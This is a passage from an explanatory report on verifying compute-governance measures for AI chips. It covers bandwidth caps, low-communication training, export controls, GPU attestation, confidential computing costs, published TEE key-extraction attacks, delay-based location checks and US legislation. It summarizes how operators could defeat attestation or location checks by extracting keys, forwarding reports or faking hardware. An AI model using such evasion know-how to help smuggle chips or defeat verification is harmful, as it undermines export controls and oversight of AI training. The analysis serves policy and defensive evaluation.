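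At the site in the example, a leak of 0.03 bits per token adds up to 12 Mb/s, enough to steal a terabyte in about eight days. The monitor would see far more than 250 answers in that time, but the larger sample helps only if the attack produces more mismatches than the calibration allows for. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking answers can limit the leak but can't remove it.

### Caps between chips

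Inside a site, a cap on the speed of the links between chips would instead be meant to let people use a large model but not train one. Training needs far more communication than use. Commonly, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different parts of the data. At each step, each group computes a gradient, a list of corrections with one number per parameter, and the groups average their gradients before continuing. When the same groups answer customers' requests, they don't need to communicate with each other.

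For a model with 100 billion parameters, a gradient with two bytes per number is 1.6 × 10¹² bits. In the usual method of averaging, each group sends about twice that amount. If each group has one link to the others, a step takes:

3.2 × 10¹² bits ÷ 400 Gb/s = 8 seconds

3.2 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1 Gb/s = 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes

Over 100,000 training steps, communication would take about nine days on the fast link and ten years on the slow one. A pod of 256 GPUs needs only about 1 Gb/s to send its text to customers, even if each packet carries a single token. A cap at that speed would therefore make this kind of training impractical while still letting the pod serve customers.

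The "fixed set" proposal would build such a cap into the hardware, so that chips could exchange data quickly only within their set. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, which could show which chips work together and limit how many can. For example, a chip might hold keys only for its own set and send all other traffic through a slow port. They intend such limits to restrict high-risk training without affecting inference or smaller training runs.

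The size of the set is hard to choose because it has to be large enough to run the biggest models efficiently but too small to train one. These requirements may already conflict if, as Cankaya expects, one NVL576 can train a frontier model. Cankaya and colleagues also cite Scher and Thiergart (2024) on enforcing bandwidth limits with network equipment outside the chips. This would avoid redesigning the chips, but hidden cables would again be a risk.

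### Training with less communication

Researchers have also found ways to train with much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In tests on models with at most 400 million parameters, DiLoCo matched the quality of ordinary training with 500 times less communication, using eight groups that synchronised every 500 steps.

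If the method works equally well in the example with 100 billion parameters, the 53 minutes of communication happens once every 500 steps, an average of 6.4 seconds per step. That is less than the 8 seconds per step that ordinary training needs on a link 400 times faster.

A regulator could respond by lowering the cap 500-fold, to 2 Mb/s. But at 250 bytes per token, this would let through only 1,000 tokens a second from a pod that can generate about 385,000, so the cap would also prevent normal use. Compressing the answers, as Greenblatt suggests, might fit them under the cap, but developers can compress training updates too.

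In 2024, Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on scattered computers, trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. According to the model's technical report, up to 14 groups of GPUs on three continents trained it on a trillion tokens. The groups synchronised about every 100 steps and sent 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which together cut communication about 400-fold. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run, in which volunteers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet.

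A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. By that measure, INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² operations and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³. The scale is growing, but Covenant-72B took about a seventh as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from the end of 2024. These results show that a cap at the speed of an ordinary internet connection can't be relied on to prevent substantial training, though they don't show that the methods work for today's largest training runs.

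### The A800 and H800

US export controls tested a much looser cap in practice. Under the rules of October 2022, a chip needed a licence to be sold to China if it exceeded a threshold for computing performance and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions. NVIDIA's A100 reached exactly 600. The company responded with the A800, which had the same computing power for AI but was limited to 400 gigabytes per second, and told Reuters that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. The H800 was also limited to 400, compared with 900 for the H100.

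Chinese companies trained large models on both the A800 and the H800. Baichuan reported in 2023 that it could train its Baichuan 2 models efficiently on 1,024 A800s. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million GPU-hours, according to its technical report. Its engineers limited communication between servers, for instance by sending each token's data to no more than four of them. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for moving data.

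The cap probably hindered DeepSeek somewhat, but nobody appears to have published results from the same training run on uncapped H100s. It also applied only to the NVLink connections within a server. Between servers, the H800 could use the same 400 Gb/s network links as an H100, so the 8 seconds per step in the example would not change. Even within a server, the H800's combined 400 gigabytes per second in both directions is 1,600 Gb/s each way, or 1,600 times the cap in the example. The A800 and H800 therefore show that this limit was too loose to prevent large-scale training, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a 1 Gb/s cap.

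In October 2023, the US Commerce Department dropped the interconnect threshold and based the rules on computing performance and on performance relative to chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had much less computing power than the H100 but the same interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes per second. In April 2025, the government required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect speed, according to an NVIDIA filing.

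## What a chip's signed statement about itself proves

A speed cap or licence check inside a chip restrains the owner only if the chip is genuine and runs the firmware its maker intended. Attestation lets a verifier check this without opening the chip, by comparing the chip's signed report with information from the maker.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the details for the H100 from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments. With the random challenge that such protocols use to keep reports fresh, the process has five steps:

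1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the GPU, where only an internal security processor can use it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, code that nobody can change checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware, and each piece then checks the next. The GPU also "measures" the firmware, which means it hashes it and keeps the hashes. It mixes some of the hashes with its built-in secret to make a second key, the attestation key, and uses the first key to sign a certificate for it.
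3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The GPU has to include the number in its report, so the owner can't reuse last month's report.
4. The GPU signs the report with the attestation key. The report has room for 64 hashes of firmware and settings, and also gives the firmware and driver versions.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, then compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA has signed.

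The signature check at start-up would accept an old firmware version that NVIDIA signed before discovering a flaw in it. The verifier can tell from the hashes which version is running.

If every step succeeds, the verifier knows that a GPU made by NVIDIA answered this challenge, that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificate, and that the GPU's measured firmware and settings match NVIDIA's reference values.

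The GPU's report covers its firmware, not the AI program it runs, so the verifier can't learn from it whether the GPU is doing anything harmful. A separate report from the server's main processor can include a hash of the software loaded at start-up, but this only identifies the program. Someone still has to read the program to find out what it does, and the same training program can produce a permitted or a forbidden model, depending on the data it receives later.

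Approved firmware can also have weaknesses. Gu and colleagues found that some control information travels between the main processor and the H100 unencrypted. Someone who controls the server could watch it, and might be able to repeat commands or change their order. The team also tried to read roughly 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control registers from outside. The GPU's firewall hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what most of these registers do. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

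A report also doesn't show how many other chips exist. An operator could have 10,000 registered GPUs sign accurate reports while running another 1,000 in a building that inspectors don't know about. The report doesn't contain a location either. Because the operator can forward a challenge to a GPU on another continent, location checks also measure how long the reply takes.

### Keeping the owner out after the report

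A report describes the GPU at one moment, so an owner with full control of the machine could change its software a second later. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected mode such as Intel's SGX, is meant to prevent this by blocking access by even the machine's administrator.

NVIDIA's confidential computing is a TEE that depends on security features in the server's main processor, which comes from Intel or AMD in the servers researchers have tested. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer) by encrypting its memory. The GPU blocks outside access to its own protected memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the virtual machine. A verifier therefore needs two reports, one from the main processor and one from the GPU.

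*SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues of 51 trusted execution environment (TEE) designs for accelerators, found that 42 rely heavily on a TEE in the main processor. Many of the designs can't withstand physical attacks because they don't encrypt memory, and most lack some of the support needed to ensure that attestation gives correct results.

Coverage also differs between generations of NVIDIA chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its NVLink connections, while Blackwell encrypts both. Later measurements confirm the NVLink encryption. But Yin and Wang write in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) that a firewall protects the GPU's memory, without encryption. Whether the memory is encrypted would make no difference to an administrator, but it might to an attacker who could open the chip's package and probe the memory inside.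 According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

### What the encryption costs

Checking a signed report takes very little time. Timings in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) imply about 14 milliseconds for a report from an Intel processor, not counting the time to create and send the report. Running the AI workload in the protected mode adds more overhead than checking the report.

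Three studies from 2026 measured this overhead by running the same work with confidential computing on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covers the H100, a Hopper chip. The other two cover Blackwell chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) covers the B200, and Yin and Wang mainly tested the B300.

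| Chips | Workload | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Answering requests, two models | 21–30% longer delays |
| 1 B200 | Small model, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| 1 B200 | 72-billion-parameter model, modified software | Usually about 1% less output |
| 4 or 8 B200s | 229-billion-parameter model, tuned settings | 1.5–4% less output |
| 8 B200s | Training | 10–13% slower |
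| 1 B300 | Several models at high load, standard software | 13–28% less output |

Computation hardly slows down. On the B300, a standard test of matrix multiplication ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The bottleneck is data transfer between the main processor and the GPU, which fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Small transfers slow down most because each has a fixed overhead, and the GPU can no longer overlap them with other work.

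Asad and Grunseid show how these small costs add up. On a B200, confidential computing adds about 12 microseconds each time the main processor hands the GPU a task. In one common setup, the processor hands over about 185 tasks for every step in which the model writes a token:

185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

The step normally takes 4.5 milliseconds, so it becomes about 50 per cent longer. Bundling the tasks removes most of this delay. In a simplified test, steps took 141 per cent longer when the processor handed over each task separately, but only 4 per cent longer when it handed them over as one bundle.

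Changing the settings also helped on the B300. With one model, confidential computing cut output from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens a second. Turning off a feature that tries to overlap transfers with computation raised it to 4,104. The feature normally speeds up the software, but with confidential computing on, the transfers run one at a time anyway. With the feature off, turning on confidential computing reduced output by only about 1 per cent.

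Once several GPUs work together, the encrypted links between them become the main source of slowdown. Asad and Grunseid measured 10 to 18 per cent less NVLink bandwidth, and small messages took about four times as long. Training therefore slows more than running a trained model, because it requires more communication between GPUs. If the 10 to 13 per cent loss held for a site with 100,000 GPUs, the site would lose the computing power of 10,000 to 13,000 of them. But neither Blackwell study measured traffic between servers, which a run of that size depends on.

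Yin and Wang had the B300s only briefly, and most of their B300 figures come from single runs. They work at Phala, which develops confidential-computing software, while Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. Both companies presumably benefit if customers believe confidential computing adds little overhead. Still, the two teams agree on the main bottleneck for a single GPU, and both published high overhead figures for standard software as well as low ones for tuned software.

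### Rubin's encrypted racks

NVIDIA says its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat describes it as the first system to offer confidential computing across a rack's CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections. It is supposed to encrypt every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The article reports no measurements of how much the encryption slows the system or how secure it is, so these remain NVIDIA's claims.

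The Blackwell measurements suggest that an independent test of Rubin should measure speed, among other things. With the same software and workload, Yin and Wang found a speed loss of about 10 per cent on a slower Blackwell chip and 26 per cent on the B300. The B300 finishes its computing sooner, but its transfers take about as long as the slower chip's. The loss could grow again on Rubin if NVIDIA has not sped up the encrypted path to the main processor.

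The reports also may not cover the equipment that connects the GPUs. Yin and Wang ran two B300s in one protected virtual machine and moved data between them at 510 gigabytes per second. They could check each GPU's report, but not the program that sets up the NVLink switches or the routing tables that direct traffic, both of which the server's owner controls. A verifier would want to know whether Rubin's reports include the program and the tables, because if they don't, the owner still controls the switches even when every report in the rack is valid.

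### From a valid signature to a true statement

A valid signature on a chip's report about a protected workload proves that the report is true only if five premises hold.

| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a signature without the key | Someone finds a flaw in the mathematics |
| Only the genuine chip can use the key | Someone extracts the key, or the maker misuses a copy |
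| The chip reports what it actually measured | The start-up code has a flaw |
| The chip that signed is in the machine doing the work | The operator forwards another machine's report |
| The protection still holds after the report | The owner finds a way to read or change the protected data |

The check against the maker's certificates tests whether the signature was made with the right key, but not who used that key. It also requires trust in the maker because, according to Sakurai, a TEE's maker knows the attestation key or the secret behind it. A bank may be happy to trust Intel with this, but a government might worry that a rival state could force a chip company based there to sign false reports.

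Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 showed that the other premises can fail too, although none of the attacks described here broke the mathematics.

### Attacks through the memory slot

Three of the attacks use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM extracted secrets from SGX, which is older than TDX, but SecurityWeek notes that they work only on servers with DDR4 memory, the previous generation. Battering RAM's device also evaded a start-up check meant to catch such interference.

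*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), whose attack was disclosed in October 2025, extended the approach to DDR5, the type of memory that current servers use. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and say a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker needs access to the memory slots and control of the server's operating system, which the machine's owner always has. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says it takes about 15.

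The team extracted the key that authenticates an Intel processor's reports, even though the processor was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. This broke the premise that only the genuine chip can use its key, because the researchers could now sign any report they liked on any computer. According to the forum post, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as fully trusted.

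The attack also bypassed NVIDIA's attestation, although Chuang and colleagues do not report extracting a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, then ran AI workloads without TEE protection. The report was accurate and its signature valid, but it did not describe the machine running the workloads. A fresh challenge does not prevent this, because the operator can forward it to the other computer and return the answer.

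On a recent AMD processor, the team extracted signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to that processor to stop similar attacks by software, but the feature doesn't protect against someone who can read the memory traffic directly. In this case, the chip's report could have been correct even though the protection failed afterward.

These results show that a GPU's report can be misleading when the processor beside it is compromised. They apply to Intel and AMD processors. They are not direct evidence against Rubin, because NVIDIA's newest racks use main processors that NVIDIA designed itself, which Chuang and colleagues do not report testing.

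*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack that used software alone, with no interposer, so keeping people away from the memory slots would not have stopped it. Researchers extracted a root secret from EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor that derives its attestation keys from this secret.

### The makers' reply

On the day TEE.fail was disclosed, Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on physical attacks of this kind. According to the forum post, AMD also considers such attacks out of scope and plans no firmware updates.

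This position is reasonable for a customer who rents servers from a large cloud company, whose guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the memory slots. It doesn't help under a treaty, where the machine's owner is the suspect and the attack that Intel and AMD exclude is the one the verifier most needs to rule out. Chuang and colleagues describe the same gap in commercial systems, where the makers of server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, but many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

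The threat model for GPUs is also inconsistent. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA assumes that an attacker may have physical access to the server and its memory, and excludes from its threat model only sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package. But the GPU's protection depends on the main processor's, and Intel and AMD exclude much simpler physical attacks on memory from their threat models.

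Because the attack costs little, a verifier has to worry about more than states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubted that confidential computing could withstand everything a state can do, and TEE.fail shows that a smuggling ring, or one disloyal technician with access to the operating system, could break the Intel and AMD versions too.

A verifier can make forgery take more work by keeping a list of every processor. As Sakurai explains, the maker's certificate ties a stolen key to the identity number of the chip it came from. If 10,000 servers all sent reports with the same number, the verifier would notice, so the operator would need to extract a key from each server. At 15 minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks for a team of ten. This estimate is rough, since nobody has reported such an attack on many servers and the 15 minutes may leave out preparation. But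 it weakens Ansari's argument that even a state could not plausibly open and modify thousands of chips, because this attack doesn't require opening them.

### Which fixes need new silicon

TEE.fail and Battering RAM share a root cause. When current server processors write the same data to the same place in memory, the encrypted version is the same each time, so someone who watches the traffic can recognise repeated values. Fixing this requires encryption that changes with every write, which software updates can't add because the encryption circuit is part of the processor. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that the problem can't be fixed through microcode, the updatable instructions inside the chip.

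Intel's older version of SGX, for personal computers, had the stronger kind of encryption, which varied on every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server version protects up to a terabyte but doesn't vary the encryption on every write. Sakurai writes that Intel discontinued the older version partly because it was slow, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026. Chuang and colleagues say that combining strong encryption with large memories needs more research.

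Similarly, an update presumably can't replace a secret fixed in manufacture, such as the one taken from the AMD processor, even if it fixes the vulnerability the attacker used. The maker can revoke a compromised chip's certificates, but only if it finds out which chip was compromised.

Closing other gaps may not require new chips. Yin and Wang suggest running the program that controls the NVLink switches in its own protected virtual machine and signing the routing tables, so that a verifier could check both. They expect a fuller solution to need hardware that sets up a trusted path between the processor and its devices.

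A quicker remedy is to check who manages a machine. In Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for each processor it keeps in a guarded building, and the certificate contains that processor's identity number. A verifier accepts a report only if the number in it matches one of these certificates. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel processors and needs no new hardware. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies.

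TEE Anchor prevents an outsider from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre. It assumes that the organisation protects its own machines, and explicitly does not cover attackers who can physically reach them. An operator under a treaty could therefore sign certificates for all its servers and then attack their memory. Inspectors could instead issue the certificates after examining each machine, but they would also need a tamper-evident enclosure to know that nobody had touched the memory slots since their visit.

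## Where a chip is

A chip's signed report doesn't include its location, so a verifier has to measure the location from outside. *Location verification* tests a claim, such as "this chip is in Malaysia", at one moment. *Tracking* means the chip or its server continuously reports its position. *Geofencing* means the chip does not work outside a permitted area. Verification and tracking only detect smuggling. Geofencing would enforce the location limit, but the chip would need a way to shut itself down.

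GPS is little help in locating a chip. Its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The leading proposal is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message.

### The delay bound

A trusted server in a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures the time until the chip returns it signed. The measurement uses only the server's clock, so the chip's owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

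Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In *t* milliseconds, a signal can therefore travel at most 200*t* kilometres, and it has to go there and back:

greatest distance from the server = 200*t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometres

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres, but only if the signal travels through ordinary fibre. The 1,500 kilometres given earlier for the same delay assumes the speed of light in a vacuum. Radio signals travel through air at nearly that speed, so a smuggler with a chain of radio masts could keep the chip up to 50% farther away than the fibre limit. A verifier who takes that possibility seriously should use the vacuum limit, 150*t*.

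Suppose an owner says a chip is in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets its reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip is within 200 kilometres of Singapore, or 300 by the stricter rule. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so any reply in under 13 milliseconds would show that the chip is not there, even if the signal travelled by radio. The margin is much smaller near the border. If the server is 100 kilometres from China, only a reply within 1 millisecond shows that the chip is outside China.

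Several servers can narrow the area further. If two servers are 1,000 kilometres apart and the chip is halfway between them, a signal travelling in a straight line takes 5 milliseconds to go from either server to the chip and back. If the chip takes 1 millisecond to answer, each server measures 6 milliseconds, which places the chip within a circle of 600 kilometres' radius around that server. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area about 200 kilometres wide and 660 long, or 8 per cent of either circle's area. A third server 500 kilometres north of the chip, also measuring 6 milliseconds, would cut the length to about 430 kilometres.

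Cables rarely run straight, though. If 700 kilometres of cable connect the chip to each server, every reply takes 8 milliseconds and the circles grow to a radius of 800 kilometres. The overlap of the first two is then 600 kilometres wide and 1,250 kilometres long, almost six times the area. O'Gara and colleagues note that network congestion also makes delay a less reliable measure of distance. Each millisecond that a message spends waiting, or that the chip spends computing its signature, adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius.

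If the verifier subtracted the time the chip normally needs, an owner could hide some of the distance by making the chip answer faster. A safer design leaves the slow step out of the measurement. In *distance bounding*, a technique from cryptography, the chip commits to a secret random number in advance. When the server's challenge arrives, the chip combines it with the secret number in one quick operation and replies. The chip signs a record of the exchange after the timing has ended.

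### Nearness but not distance

An owner can delay a reply, for example by holding it or sending it by a longer route, but cannot make it travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because it could be in China or in Malaysia behind a congested link. The verifier should repeat the test and keep the shortest time, since one quick reply is enough to prove that the chip is near even if all the others are slow.

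An export rule based on this method has to put the burden of proof on the owner. For example, it could treat a chip as missing if a week passes without a quick reply from its declared area. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that this requires honest servers nearby. Without them, the owner can add delay until the circle is too large to be useful.

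Some methods estimate the most likely location instead of calculating a limit. O'Gara and colleagues cite one from Kohls and Diaz (2022), which searches for the position that best fits the distances estimated from several servers. This can be more precise if the owner is honest, but a dishonest owner could shift the estimate by adding a different delay for each server.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn of the opposite trick, in which an owner uses private fibre or other fast connections to make a distant chip seem closer. This works against a method that assumes typical internet speeds, but not against a limit calculated from the speed of light, as long as the verifier has chosen the right speed.

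### The key, the reply and the servers

The limit applies to the device that signed the reply, which is the chip only if the private key has never left it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls key extraction the main security issue, because another chip could use the key to answer in place of the missing one. A smuggler who copied the key from a chip in China to a computer in Johor would pass every test. The attacks described in the previous section extracted keys from server processors, not GPUs, but they show that a chip's private key can be stolen.

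The reply must also be new, which the random number ensures. The server must time the signed reply, not an unsigned one such as the automatic answer to a ping. Forwarding can defeat ordinary attestation, but it doesn't help here because sending the challenge on to China and back adds to the delay.

The last premise is that the servers report their real measurements and are where the verifier thinks they are. Suppose an attacker takes over the Singapore server and makes it report 2 milliseconds for a chip in Guangzhou. A correct measurement of 40 milliseconds from Kuala Lumpur can't disprove this, because it shows only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometres, and both Singapore and Guangzhou are. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of servers near countries where the risk of smuggling is high, plus a registry of each chip's declared location. Dense networks help against a corrupted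 server only if the same attacker can't take over all the servers near a site.

### Trials on rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay tested whether rented GPUs were in the data centres their providers had named. They first measured from a rented machine in Sofia to 30 reference points. They then measured to two other machines from devices in RIPE Atlas, a worldwide measurement network.

| Machine | Measurements used | Tightest limit | False locations ruled out |
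|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machine in Sofia | To 30 reference points | 3,168 km | 9 of 10 |
| V100 | From 167 devices | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | From 168 devices | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

The first attempt was too imprecise to rule out Reykjavik. It used test messages that networks give low priority and may route indirectly. The B200 result came mainly from one device that got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79-kilometre figure. Alpay and Alpay report that the measurements together placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed site and the V100 within 270 kilometres. The V100 had no honest measuring device as close to it.

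In the B200 trial, a 169th device reported an answer in under a millisecond from a place too far away for that to be possible. Alpay and Alpay attributed this to a wrong entry for the device's location. They could safely discard the reading because it was inconsistent with the other 168. With only two or three servers, one wrong location entry could determine the result.

The trial has a larger gap, because it timed the host computer's network connection rather than a signed reply from the GPU. A cheap computer at the claimed site could have replied while the GPU worked somewhere else. To close the gap, Alpay and Alpay propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint, the pattern of small differences in how fast different parts of the chip reach memory. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) pursues the same idea.

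But a full snapshot of the B200 took about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a signal to travel 500,000 kilometres through fibre. The fingerprint can therefore help show which GPU did the work, but it can't show that the same GPU answered in 0.79 milliseconds.

There is less evidence for signed replies. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on the H100, and Transformer adds that the demonstration used servers in Google's cloud. Neither gives a measured error. The providers in Alpay and Alpay's trial had no particular reason to cheat, so the published results show how accurate the method is when owners cooperate.

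### Cost, and chips still in their crates

The cost estimates come from a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Avellar and Grunewald cite it for a cost of less than $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. Transformer reports the same institute's estimate as 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each per year, which gives the same range. Ansari cites the 2024 report for a much lower figure, under $1 million over several years for several dozen servers. At $25,000 each per year, 40 servers would cost $1 million in one year, so the lower figure must be based on cheaper servers. Even the higher figure is a small expense for a major chip maker.

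A chip can't respond to a location check while it sits in a crate or a warehouse, but smuggling typically happens in transit, according to investigations that Transformer cites. The check would reveal that chips had never come online at their declared site, but perhaps only weeks after they had reached China.

Fake hardware can fool inspectors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working copies, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of servers that had already left. A delay check would have exposed the copies because they could not have signed a challenge.

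Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to deliver a few randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours to a place such as a US embassy, where staff would check them and send them back. If a tenth of an owner's chips are missing, 29 requests have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The burden on the owner would be modest. In a study of 1,056 GPUs cited in the same paper, operators had to replace about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips already swaps about 45 a year.

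However, a smuggler who can get a chip through customs has time to fly it back from southern China to Singapore before the deadline, since the flight takes about four hours.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has developed its own location check as part of Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring data-centre chips. In December 2025, NVIDIA presented the software as optional and emphasised its use in keeping GPUs running. The service became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

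The customer installs a program on each server. According to NVIDIA, the program reads data such as temperature, power use, errors and how busy the GPUs are, and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. The program can't change the server's settings, and its code is public. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, it also has the GPU sign a report on its firmware and settings, daily or on request. The service monitors older Hopper chips too, but without the signed reports. The omission matters because Hopper chips such as the H100 have been openly on sale in a Shenzhen market, according to a New York Times report that Transformer cites.

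How the service determines location is less clear. TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report, says it uses data from the GPU and the time taken to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. The result is said to be approximate, as with other internet-based location services. NVIDIA's description from May 2026 mentions no measurement of delay, gives no accuracy figure and cites no outside test, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPU signs the reply that NVIDIA times. If the reply comes instead from the program on the server, which belongs to the party under suspicion, the service has the same gap as Alpay and Alpay's trial.

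On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the service. They would use it to show the US Bureau of Industry and Security which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

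NVIDIA's announcement left out much that an evaluation would need. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave no start date and did not explain how the location check will work in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

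NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about half the number in Colossus 1 alone. The owners of the covered GPUs joined while the service was optional and smugglers had good reason to stay out, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the service catches smuggling. The new requirement reaches some of the owners who would not have volunteered. Suppliers' interest in sales could matter as much to its success as the technology. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a supplier with a hub in Malaysia said his company would adopt the tool if doing so helped customers get approval to buy chips.

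### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some form of location check compulsory for chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the matching bill unanimously in March 2026. The text that Avellar and Grunewald quote requires location verification using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. Delay measurement would qualify, but the bill doesn't require it.

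By early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed, approved it on 3 December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this account to unnamed people, who also said the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

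According to Eastland, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Depending on how the department defines inventory monitoring, a chip maker might be able to comply without measuring delays. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard.

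NVIDIA and other chip companies resisted the bill at first. An industry group that included NVIDIA said tracking chips was untested and might not be technically possible. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and another trade body called the requirements burdensome and asked for a full feasibility review first. Critics also disputed the bill's 180-day deadline, telling Transformer that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, replied that the necessary key is already inside NVIDIA's processors, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought six months might be enough.

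NVIDIA's new requirement makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. But no published trial has tested a location check against an owner trying to defeat it, so the objection that tracking is untested is still partly right.

Scott gave his approval shortly before a Senate Banking Committee hearing at which NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about how the company's chips had reached China. The hearing produced no decision about location checks. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang told senators he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". He also presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling.

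At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, when he said he had counted every one of its chips. She said some of them had since reportedly turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and wanted to get to the bottom of the reports (Global Times, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*).

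### China's concern about back doors

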